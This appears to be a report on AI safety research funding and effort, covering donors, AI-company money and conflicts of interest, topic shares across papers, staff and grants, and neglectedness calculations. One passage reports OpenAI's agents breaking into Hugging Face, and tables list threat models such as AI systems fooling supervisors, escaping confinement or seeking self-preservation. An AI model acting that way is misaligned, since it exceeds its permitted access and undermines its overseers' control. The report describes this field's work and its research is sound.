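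In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness. Its second call offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million each, but the programme's budget can't be estimated without knowing the number of awards.

Donated computing power is hard to value, though offers of it are easy to find. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years, or $50 million a year, to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is NVIDIA's own valuation, and its cost may be much lower. Smaller offers have no published total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers up to $50,000 in credits per project for research on models whose weights anyone can download.

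The parts that can be estimated total about $130 million to $450 million a year. They should stay separate from the grant total, because a donor cannot redirect a company's safety team and the company may value the team's work for commercial reasons. But they do mean that a substantial share of the money for AI safety research comes from outside philanthropy.

### A critic's tally

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who is critical of the field, put the total at $2.88 billion in October 2026, about five times Manifund's figure for 2025. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported a version of her tally that came to more than $1 billion. It covered what a small circle of donors had given towards studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The donors were connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. They included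 Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The most important difference is the period covered. The earlier tally counted giving over many years. If the new one does too, it should be compared with the $3.5 billion in Manifund's Trace database. The two figures are fairly close, given that neither uses an agreed definition of what counts.

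They also treat past donors differently. Manifund made its list for people who are looking for money now, so it has no row for Bankman-Fried, whose fortune disappeared in 2022. The table also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Buterin in 2021. The institute's own list of grants for 2025 comes to $7.08 million. Buterin's gift is almost a hundred times larger than that, so a total depends heavily on whether it counts the money the institute received in 2021 or the money it granted to others in 2025.

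Weiss-Blatt maps hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it, and argues that much of their money comes from the same few people. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used her work to argue that these donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. Manifund's figures support her claim that the funding is concentrated, but they cannot support his claim, because the size of a donation doesn't show what the public would have thought without it, and much of the money pays for technical research that few voters have heard of.

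### How the money depends on AI companies

So far the largest share of funding has come from a Facebook fortune. The next large source is likely to be shares in the companies whose systems safety researchers study. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rounded this to "$40-ish billion dollars a year" in his interview with Smith and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations.

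That figure covers every cause, including medical research and global health. If 5% went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.85 billion a year, which would double even the high estimate for 2026. At 1%, it would receive $370 million, less than Coefficient already gives. Nobody knows what share AI safety will receive. Berger told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because the donors at Anthropic are individuals who will decide separately.

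The first condition for this wave was met on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The company and a few shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. The $83 price was above the expected range and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026).

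Hardly any of that money went to potential donors. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering, while existing shareholders sold less than $2 billion in shares. The listing matters to charities mainly because founders and employees can now sell or donate shares at a public price. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. At the listing price, each 1% of the company that a co-founder owns would provide $12 billion for charity, whenever they choose to give it.

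Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, to a new Public Benefit Fund. AI safety is only one of the fund's purposes. In October the plan still needed shareholders' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). If the board agrees, the fund could receive another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's valuation above a set level.

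These sums can shrink quickly. On 5 November, two weeks before the listing, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% in a day, and the financial site 24/7 Wall St. reported that the main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors still paid more than expected for Anthropic, so the fall has not closed off the new money, but a much larger one could. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported that the AI model Claude had put the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. A loss of that size would cut Ransohoff's $37 billion a year to about $7 billion.

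Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of money in AI, so a crash might reduce existing budgets as well as new ones. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that money for examining AI companies would then disappear just when the case for examining them became stronger. One of Chen's commenters suggested instead that money would matter much less if AI had stalled. The commenter is right if shares fall because progress has slowed. But if they fall because of a price war or a government takeover of one of the companies, the systems could remain just as dangerous and there would be less money to study them.

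Funders are already acting on the expectation of new money. Coefficient Giving wants its grantees to expand now so that they can use larger sums well later, and Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gives the same reason for faster spending on global health. Organisations need time to hire and plan, but those that expand for money that never arrives will have salaries they cannot pay. Something like this happened in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's exchange and left grantees without money they had counted on. A grantee can protect itself by asking for several years of money in advance, which is a good argument for long commitments, even though they make the annual totals hard to interpret.

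The other worry is that donors have an interest in what the research finds. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, and that he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI has lowered companies' ratings three times, so it does not simply favor them. The article objects to the arrangement and to SaferAI's lack of a published conflict-of-interest policy. The objection seems fair, and a policy would be easy to write.

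Independent investigators raise a similar problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood and METR to investigate. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger defended this use of philanthropy by saying that governments move slowly and, of the companies, that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also denied that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation". That denial will be harder to maintain if Anthropic's employees become some of Coefficient's largest donors, particularly when a grantee has to criticise Anthropic or praise a competitor.

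Some funders have set rules about this. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient announced in October that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, will by default donate all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they gain nothing when a policy they fund raises a company's value. The charity says Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars under this arrangement by the end of 2027, although the shares' eventual value is uncertain. The arrangement removes one direct financial interest, but it doesn't cover shares that future donors own themselves, and those donors could still prefer research that makes their former employer look careful.

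## Which research topics get the effort

Interpretability gets more measured effort than any other technical topic in AI safety. It accounts for 28–35% of safety papers at the main conferences and, in the most detailed estimate by research agenda, about a third of the people. Agent foundations and similar theory get 1–3% by the same measures. For many topics in between, the share depends on whether one counts papers, people, training projects or grants, because some researchers rarely publish at conferences and few funders sort their grants by topic.

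### Conference papers

The study of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers used in the first section covers 2019 to 2026. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 accepted papers and classified each as frontier-AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 topics. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), although the 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS.

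Silva applied a similar scheme to ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. These were the same three, a fourth on AI in general, three on language processing and three on ethics.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
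| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards, such as filters that block harmful outputs | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Model organisms | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
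| All safety papers, including topics not shown | 2,328 | 2,182 |

The two studies agree closely on growth. Both put safety at 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 and about 4% in 2024, and their figures for 2025 are 6.1% and 6.4%. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both used DeepSeek language models and almost the same four classes.

Some of the differences between the two studies come from how they label topics. Their shares for red-teaming and for adversarial robustness differ a lot, but the combined share is the same in both. Silva's list has a topic for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers. The other study has no such topic, which may help explain why it found five times as many papers on dangerous-capability evaluations as Silva did.

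The studies also cover different papers. In the three-conference study, 43% of the safety papers date from 2026, a year Silva left out. Silva's second pass removed papers in which safety was only a side note, cutting the total from 3,172 to 2,182. Nobody has measured how much each of these choices contributes to the seven-point gap in interpretability's share, so a range of 28–35% reflects the uncertainty better than either figure alone.

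The two studies also disagree about the early years. In the three-conference study, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data, work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Much of this difference is probably because Silva excluded attacks on narrow vision models, and most early robustness research was about image classifiers. One study also had only 26 safety papers for 2020 and the other 34, so classifying a few papers differently could change the order of topics.

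A topic's share of papers can fall even when its output doesn't. Agent foundations dropped from 17.6% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although the number of papers went from 6 to about 8. Its share fell because the rest of the field grew much faster.

A shrinking share of safety papers has ties to dedicated safety organisations, training programmes or funders. The three-conference study searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for known groups of these kinds, and found at least one in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 that could be checked from 2026. The number of papers with such ties grew thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56% to 16%. The study estimates that its search missed roughly a tenth of the ties, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share by only one or two percentage points.

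Each topic's share of conference papers therefore mostly shows what university and company researchers outside the ecosystem work on. A funder who wants to know how the dedicated organisations divide their staff among topics needs a different measure.

### Safety and ethics as separate literatures

The wider literature on harm from AI is split between safety and ethics. In Silva's data, ethics stayed at 5–7% of accepted papers, and safety overtook it in 2025 with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, while about two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the machine-learning and language conferences.

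Silva counted nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the whole period. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers over roughly the same years, with 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two. Most of the difference comes from their broader definition of safety. They also sorted papers by keywords, so they counted a paper as mixed if it used terms from both fields.

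Roytburg and Miller's results suggest that a few papers connect the two communities. 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the links between them. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one community rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. But 51% of researchers with at least two papers had a mixed record, so many individuals use both vocabularies.

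Safety and ethics research differ more clearly in their methods than in who does the work. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers include a study of people, compared with 10% of ethics papers. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, but that figure is low partly because the coding did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone.

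This split affects the topic shares. Several papers in Silva's collection show that toxicity filters or alignment training can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers examine safety methods but were framed and published as ethics, so a count of safety research on alignment training will miss them. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities.

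### People by research agenda

The 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety divides technical work into 74 research agendas and gives a rough number or range of full-time equivalents for 63 of them. It also lists the year's papers, the main researchers and the funders. The table below adds up the ranges within each of the review's families of agendas, counting "100+" as 100.

| Family of agendas | Agendas | Papers | Sum of FTE ranges | Agendas with no estimate |
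|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box work: interpretability and related methods | 14 | 202 | 384–934 | 0 |
| Evaluations, including red-teaming | 12 | 183 | 361–690 | 0 |
| Black-box work: training, data, safeguards and control | 25 | 222 | 311–915 | 9 |
| Alignment among several AI systems or groups of people | 6 | 62 | 40–65 | 0 |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 | 20–80 | 1 |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 9 | 65 | 14–73 | 1 |
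| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 12–115 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 772 | 1,142–2,872 | 11 |

The total is much too large to be a headcount. Even its lower end is nearly twice McAleese's 600 technical FTEs, partly because the same people appear under several agendas. For example, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" are both listed at 30–60 FTEs, and their lists of researchers begin with the same names.

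The shares are more useful than the sums. White-box work makes up 34% of the total at the low ends of the ranges and 33% at the high ends, while theory makes up 1% and 3%. But nine of the 25 black-box agendas have no estimate, including the one on adjusting a model's weights after its initial training, which is standard practice at every large AI company. Including the missing estimates would lower interpretability's share, perhaps towards the 20% in McAleese's table.

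Some estimates span a factor of ten, such as 5–50 people for control and 10–100 for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Ranges this wide are enough to distinguish large topics from tiny ones, but not to rank the topics in the middle.

The review also records how difficult each agenda assumes alignment will be. Eighteen of the 74 agendas aim at the worst case, such as a system that tries to defeat its overseers. These include six of the nine theory agendas but only one of the 25 black-box agendas, control. Worst-case research is therefore concentrated in some of the smallest groups, along with a few interpretability and evaluation projects.

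The review also counts agendas by the underlying problem each one addresses. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) uses 13 problems, adapted from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad.

| Core problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
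| A superintelligent system could hack its software supervisors | 13 |
| Capable systems tend to seek power and self-preservation | 8 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
| Corrigibility conflicts with pursuing a goal | 6 |
| Averting catastrophe should be fair and not concentrate power | 4 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe system first | 3 |
| Humans may be unable to bargain with a superintelligent system | 3 |
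| Humanlike minds or goals are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Actions that would avert catastrophe may need dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Plans that would avert catastrophe may be too complex to check | 0 |

One agenda can address several problems, so these numbers add up to 128. The three largest account for 79, or 62%. The counts give a sense of which problems researchers have in mind, but they are a poor measure of effort because reverse-engineering neural networks, with 100–200 people, counts the same as an agenda with fewer than ten.

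The low counts have different causes. Only six agendas deal with corrigibility because the area is small. The review's agenda on corrigibility itself has 1–10 people and nine papers. Only three deal with someone else deploying first because the review covers only technical research, and competition between developers is mainly a matter for governments and company policy.

### Projects offered to newcomers

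The projects that training programmes list indicate what senior researchers want done next. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentors' research streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp list publicly, and labelled each by theme. Garg calls a fellowship project "more like a bet than a menu", because a mentor has to commit time to it.

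This measure picks up new topics early, since a mentor can list a project long before it has results. It also includes governance, which the technical reviews leave out. But it gives a project with one part-time student the same weight as one with a full-time team, and a public list doesn't show which projects attracted anyone.

The mix of topics is different at SPAR, which matches newcomers with research mentors. SPAR's *Research Projects* lists 137 projects for spring 2026 with topic tags, and a project can have several. The tags on the first 53 projects divide as follows.

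| Tag | Projects out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Any kind of governance or policy | 19 |
| Alignment | 11 |
| AI security | 10 |
| Evaluations, including of behaviour | 8 |
| AI control | 7 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 6 |
| Biosecurity | 5 |
| Scalable oversight | 1 |

Interpretability makes up 11% of this sample, about a third of its share of conference papers, while governance makes up 36%. None of the 53 projects is tagged as agent foundations. The other 84 projects may divide differently, and one programme may not be typical of the four.

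A few mentors who each offer several projects can also skew the count. Four people offered ten of the 19 governance projects. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for instance, offered three on monitoring AI chips to verify international agreements. Anyone using fellowship lists to measure effort should count mentors as well as projects.

### Grants by topic

Grants are the hardest of the four to sort by topic. A researcher's 2026 dataset on the field's history covers 323 events and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026. It includes 79 itemised grants and public programmes worth $764 million, of which $680 million has a specific direction. Of that $680 million, field-building received $326 million (48%), evaluations $97 million (14%), and interpretability $1.04 million (about 0.2%).

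The dataset's total for interpretability funding can't be close to complete. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 for a single interpretability group led by Atticus Geiger, which is 71% of that total. It also asked for more interpretability work in its 2025 call for technical proposals, which included activation monitoring, toy models for interpretability and ways to find how a network represents concepts (Open Philanthropy, 2025).

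The $97 million total for evaluations depends on how the compiler classified public money. About $76 million of it consists of budgets for government bodies in Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United States that also do other work. The compiler counted the £100 million that Britain gave its AI taskforce, the forerunner of the UK AI Security Institute, as field-building. Evaluations were a large part of the institute's work, and moving that entry to evaluations would raise their total to about $222 million.

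Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants to Resolution and to Redwood, the lab most closely associated with control, make up almost a quarter of what the funder expects to commit that year, so a breakdown that stops in 2025 misses a major change. A better count would start from Manifund's *Trace* database and classify each grant by topic, based on what the recipient planned to do.

### The four measures together

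The table below shows the measures side by side. The grant column mixes totals from the history dataset with single large grants, because no consistent series covers every topic.

| Topic | Share of conference papers | FTEs in the Shallow Review | SPAR projects, out of 53 | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28–35% | 384–934 | 6 | $1 million, far too low |
| Alignment training | 18–20% | Mostly blank | 11 with the broader tag "alignment" | No separate figure |
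| Red-teaming and adversarial robustness | 25% | 100 or more | No separate tag | No separate figure |
| Evaluations, without red-teaming | 1–4% for dangerous capabilities and scheming | 261 or more | 8 | $97 million, mostly government budgets |
| Scalable oversight | 5–7% | 20–80, without debate | 1 | No separate figure |
| Control | Under 0.5% | 5–50 | 7 | Over $70 million to Redwood in 2026 |
| Agent foundations and similar theory | 1–2% | 14–73 | 0 | No separate figure |
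| Governance | 1% | Not covered | 19 | $18 million in 2023 |

Interpretability is large and theory is small by counts of both papers and people, and the SPAR sample supports the finding about theory. Scalable oversight is fairly small by all three measures. These findings are robust enough to use, because the measures have different weaknesses and are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. They don't show that the division is bad, since a topic may be small for good reasons.

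Control research looks much smaller in conference proceedings than it does by other measures. The proceedings contain nine papers on control over eight years, while the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 22 papers and reports for 2025 alone. Seven of the 53 SPAR projects have the control tag, the same number as have at least one interpretability tag, and the topic's best-known lab has one of the largest grants in the field.

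Much of the gap comes from where people publish. The history dataset contains 3,813 safety preprints from 2025, about five times the 744 safety papers that the three conferences accepted that year. The ratio is only approximate because the definitions differ, but it shows how much the proceedings leave out. Nonprofits and companies have less reason than universities to wait for a conference. Anthropic's best-known studies of deception, including the sleeper-agent study, first appeared as preprints or on its website.

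Topic labels also undercount some kinds of work. If a classifier allows only one main topic per paper, it will count a study that tests alignment training on a model organism (a deliberately flawed model) only as alignment training. That helps explain why model organisms have only five papers in one study and three in the other. The Shallow Review has no "model organisms" agenda, but it lists 17 papers and 10–50 people under emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it misbehave much more widely. Many of those experiments create model organisms. At SPAR, a project to build "a model organism of illegible reasoning" is tagged only "chain of thought".

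So a low count should prompt a further search before anyone calls a topic empty. That search should cover preprints, organisations' own reports and forum posts, using several names for the topic, and then include asking one or two people who work on related topics. If the topic still looks empty after that, it probably is.

### Money and attention at different times

The history dataset also compares grants with research attention, measured by counting preprints that match a set of keywords. The predicted count for each research direction is its grant money multiplied by the field's average number of preprints per dollar. Interpretability had 37 times as many preprints as predicted. Governance, scalable oversight and agent foundations had fewer than predicted.

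The factor of 37 is much less reliable than it appears, because it depends on the $1.04 million total for interpretability. If interpretability had actually received about $38 million, the gap would disappear. The dataset records a $50 million investment in the interpretability company Goodfire but excludes it from the comparison because investors expect a return. It also omits salaries at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which fund a good deal of interpretability research. Attention to interpretability did grow, with preprints rising from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the dataset is too incomplete to show that funding didn't grow too.

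Governance is a more convincing case of funding growing before publications did. Grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023, while publications lagged. But policy researchers often write briefs for officials, which preprint counts miss, so some of the apparent lag is probably permanent.

Evaluations seem to follow the opposite order, with organisations forming before the money arrived. METR's predecessor started testing models for dangerous capabilities in 2022, and Apollo Research, another testing group, followed in 2023, but the dataset has no itemised funding for evaluations before 2024. Someone must have paid those early staff, so part of the delay comes from incomplete records. It is more plausible that large government budgets came after the first organisations had shown what testing involved.

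The dataset counts Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood of $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022 as funding for control, which puts the money before the increase in papers on the topic. Redwood had not yet set out its control agenda, which it did by 2023, so the compiler seems to have classified the grants by what Redwood later became known for. Open Philanthropy funded a research group that went on to develop a new topic, rather than choosing the topic two years early.

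Foundational and strategic work made up 67% of the dataset's events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% from 2024 to mid-2026, while technical work grew to about 60%. The 67% figure is based on only nine events, but changes at two organisations also suggest a decline in foundational and strategic work. MIRI, where agent foundations began, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which did much of the early strategic work, closed the same year.

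Someone choosing a topic now may find it much more crowded than paper counts suggest, because papers appear well after the grants that pay for them. A researcher hired with Redwood's or Resolution's 2026 grant may need a year to produce a result and several more months to get it through peer review, so the effect may not show up in conference proceedings until 2028.

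## How neglectedness is estimated

Funders and career advisers usually use the importance–tractability–neglectedness framework to estimate what one more person, dollar or paper would achieve, which a count alone doesn't show. Coefficient Giving created the framework, and 80,000 Hours and staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute later made it quantitative.

### Three ratios

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good done by an extra dollar into three parts.

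- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle quantities and leaves the good done per extra dollar. A year of someone's work can replace the dollar. Suppose solving a problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of it, and it receives $100 million a year. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it does 1 unit of good. If the problem already received $1 billion a year, the same $1 million would be a 0.1% increase and would do a tenth as much good.

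In a talk on how to find the best opportunities to do good, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) gave a version in derivatives. With V for value, S for the share solved and W for the work being done, it is:

dV/dW = (dV/dS) × (dS ÷ dW/W) × (1/W)

The middle term measures how much more of the problem a small proportional increase in work would solve. Cotton-Barratt called the last term "uncrowdedness", because people sometimes use "neglected" to mean that a problem deserves more resources. The term, 1/W, depends only on how much work is already going on, so a hopeless problem and a promising one are equally uncrowded if they receive the same amount of work.

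*Against neglectedness*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that because the middle quantities cancel, one could equally well insert the number of dragons in Westeros. The algebra is correct, and Cotton-Barratt himself called the factorisation mathematically trivial. But the split is useful only if its parts are easier to estimate than the whole. People can't estimate the good done per dragon, but they can form a rough view of what doubling a field would achieve.

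80,000 Hours converts each factor into points, two for every tenfold difference, so that the scores can be added instead of multiplied. On its neglectedness scale, a problem scores 6 if it receives $100 million a year or has 1,000 full-time staff, and 4 if it receives $1 billion or has 10,000. When money and staff give different scores, the lower one counts. Manifund's figure of $566 million for AI safety in 2025 gives a score of 4.5 and McAleese's figure of 1,100 people gives 5.9, so the field scores 4.5. The $1,852 million that Manifund expects for 2026 would lower the score to 3.5.

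80,000 Hours regards a difference of 3 points or less between two problems' total scores as a close call, so a single point will seldom decide whether AI or another cause comes first. A point matters more to someone who has already chosen AI safety and wants to know how much less a dollar buys than it did a year ago.

### Why logarithmic returns give 1/R

Let R be the resources a problem already receives. The neglectedness ratio equals 1/R by definition, but marginal value is proportional to 1/R only if tractability stays the same as the field grows. This is the assumption of logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources buys the same amount of progress. If P is the share of the problem solved, then

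P = c + k ln R

where ln is the natural logarithm and c and k are constants. The slope of this curve is k/R. If solving the whole problem is worth B, the next dollar is worth B × k/R.

Going from $10 million to $20 million then buys as much progress as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, which costs a hundred times more. A doubling always solves k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. The early dollars of a doubling achieve more than the later ones, so someone who estimates that a doubling would solve 10% of a problem and divides that 10% by R understates the next dollar's value by 31%.

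Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern in research. In his model, a field has many separate problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, with no link between difficulty and benefit. Researchers solve the easy ones first. The next batch contains about as many problems and brings about as much benefit, but each problem costs ten times as much to solve, so progress per dollar falls to a tenth. The result holds approximately even if researchers work on every problem at once, so it doesn't require them to choose well.

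The data fit logarithmic returns reasonably well. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown roughly linearly despite exponentially rising spending. But Roland Wagner-Döbler found this logarithmic pattern only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of all contributors, so returns diminished more slowly. The number of first-rate contributors is a doubtful measure of progress, but the finding matters here because AI safety is a young field.

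The same formula can apply to one large problem that is solved all at once. Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how much work the problem needs, and that each doubling of total effort, up to some limit, is equally likely to be the one that solves it. If the chance of success is p by the time resources have grown by a factor of m, then k = p/ln m. For example, if nuclear fusion receives $5 billion a year, would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and has an even chance of success by the time resources are 100 times larger, each extra dollar is worth about $22. If an even chance of success needed 10,000 times the resources instead, each extra dollar would still be worth about $11, because the logarithm only doubles.

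Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability usually varies less than the other two factors. The exceptions are problems that are probably impossible and problems that certainly can't be solved soon, such as sending people to other stars.

### What recent growth does to the next dollar

If Manifund's forecast is right, funding will rise from $566 million in 2025 to $1,852 million in 2026. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar in 2026 would then be worth 31% (566/1,852) of what it was worth in 2025.

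Returns may diminish faster or more slowly than that. A common generalisation makes marginal value proportional to R^(−η), where a larger η (eta) means faster-diminishing returns. When η = 1, returns are logarithmic. When η = 0.5, total progress grows with the square root of resources, as in Wagner-Döbler's young fields. When η = 2, each doubling of resources adds half as much progress as the one before. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 in 2021 to model GiveWell's returns, but later described logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking.

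The table shows the value of the next dollar or person as a percentage of its earlier value.

| Change in resources | η = 0.375 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding, high estimate, $566m to $1,852m | 64% | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Funding, low estimate, $415m to $982m | 72% | 65% | 42% | 18% |
| Headcount, 400 to 1,100 | 68% | 60% | 36% | 13% |

For a young field with many unexplored questions, η between 0.5 and 1 seems most plausible. In that range, a dollar in 2026 buys about one-third to two-thirds of what it bought in 2025. η could be higher over a single year, because money can arrive faster than organisations can hire and grantmakers can find good projects. The headcount row covers three years, and the later count has a broader scope, so the value of an additional person has probably fallen less than the row shows.

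These percentages apply only to the next dollar. Under logarithmic returns, the first dollar of the extra $1,286 million is worth as much as a dollar was in 2025, the last is worth 31% as much, and the average is worth 52% as much. The figure for the last dollar is the relevant one for a donor giving $10,000, while the average is relevant to whether the whole expansion was worthwhile.

Money and people also affect each other's value. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. Suppose progress grows with the square root of those effective resources. If F is funding and T is the number of people, the value of one more person is proportional to F^(0.25) × T^(−0.75). With funding up by a factor of 3.3 and the workforce up by 40%, another researcher would be worth about 4% more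 than before, while another dollar would be worth 45% of its earlier value. Under logarithmic returns, another researcher would be worth 71% of the earlier value and another dollar 31%. In both cases an extra dollar keeps much less of its earlier value than an extra researcher does, so it's a mistake to apply the 31% to someone deciding whether to join the field.

Estimating neglectedness also requires choosing whether R counts this year's resources or everything spent so far. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* contrasts malaria nets, which wear out after about two years, with a malaria vaccine, which someone has to invent only once. Recent spending matters for nets, while the whole history of research matters for the vaccine.

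Much AI safety research resembles the vaccine. If the $3.5 billion in Manifund's database already includes all the money expected in 2026, the total roughly doubled during the year, and a dollar at the end of the year was worth 47% as much as a dollar at the beginning. If it includes none of that money, the figure is 65%, and both figures are well above 31%. But evaluations of each new model are more like the nets, because last year's tests can't show what this year's model will do.

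### When importance or urgency makes up for crowding

The full expression for marginal value is B × k × R^(−η). If R rises, the next dollar keeps its value only if B × k rises by a factor of (new R ÷ old R)^η. For Manifund's funding figures, that factor is 1.8 when η = 0.5, 3.3 when η = 1 and 10.7 when η = 2.

Someone's estimate of the risk can double. Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5% in 2021, and later raised it to above 10%, according to 80,000 Hours. He made that revision well before the recent rise in funding, but it illustrates how large a change can be. If B doubles while funding grows from $566 million to $1,852 million, the next dollar is worth 61% of its earlier value under logarithmic returns and 111% with η = 0.5. So a doubled risk would outweigh the crowding only if returns diminish slowly.

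This offset has a limit because a probability can't exceed 100%, so anyone who already put the risk above 31% can't multiply it by 3.3. The reason the estimate rose also matters. If alignment has turned out to be harder than expected, B goes up but k probably goes down, and the next dollar could be worth less. News that companies are being more careless than expected might raise B without changing k much.

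A similar calculation works for urgency. Suppose research helps only if it is finished before a certain date, and that total spending up to that date determines how much researchers learn. If the total starts at $3.5 billion and rises by $1.85 billion a year, it would reach $9 billion after three years and $22 billion after ten. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar given today would be worth 2.4 times as much to a donor who expects to have three years as to one who expects ten.

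But if the new fortunes from AI companies doubled yearly funding to $3.7 billion, the three-year total would be $14.6 billion, and the advantage over the original ten-year case would shrink to a factor of 1.5. A short deadline also lowers k by ruling out slow research, such as projects that need several rounds of experiments. Urgency is therefore a good reason to give sooner to work that can finish in time, but only a weak reason to value every kind of work more highly.

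### Comparing subfields

In the study of three machine-learning conferences, interpretability had 657 papers, about 24 times as many as agent foundations, which had 27. If R is the number of papers, B and k are the same for both topics, and returns are logarithmic, the formula implies that another researcher would do about 24 times as much good in agent foundations as in interpretability. With η = 0.5, the ratio would be only 4.9.

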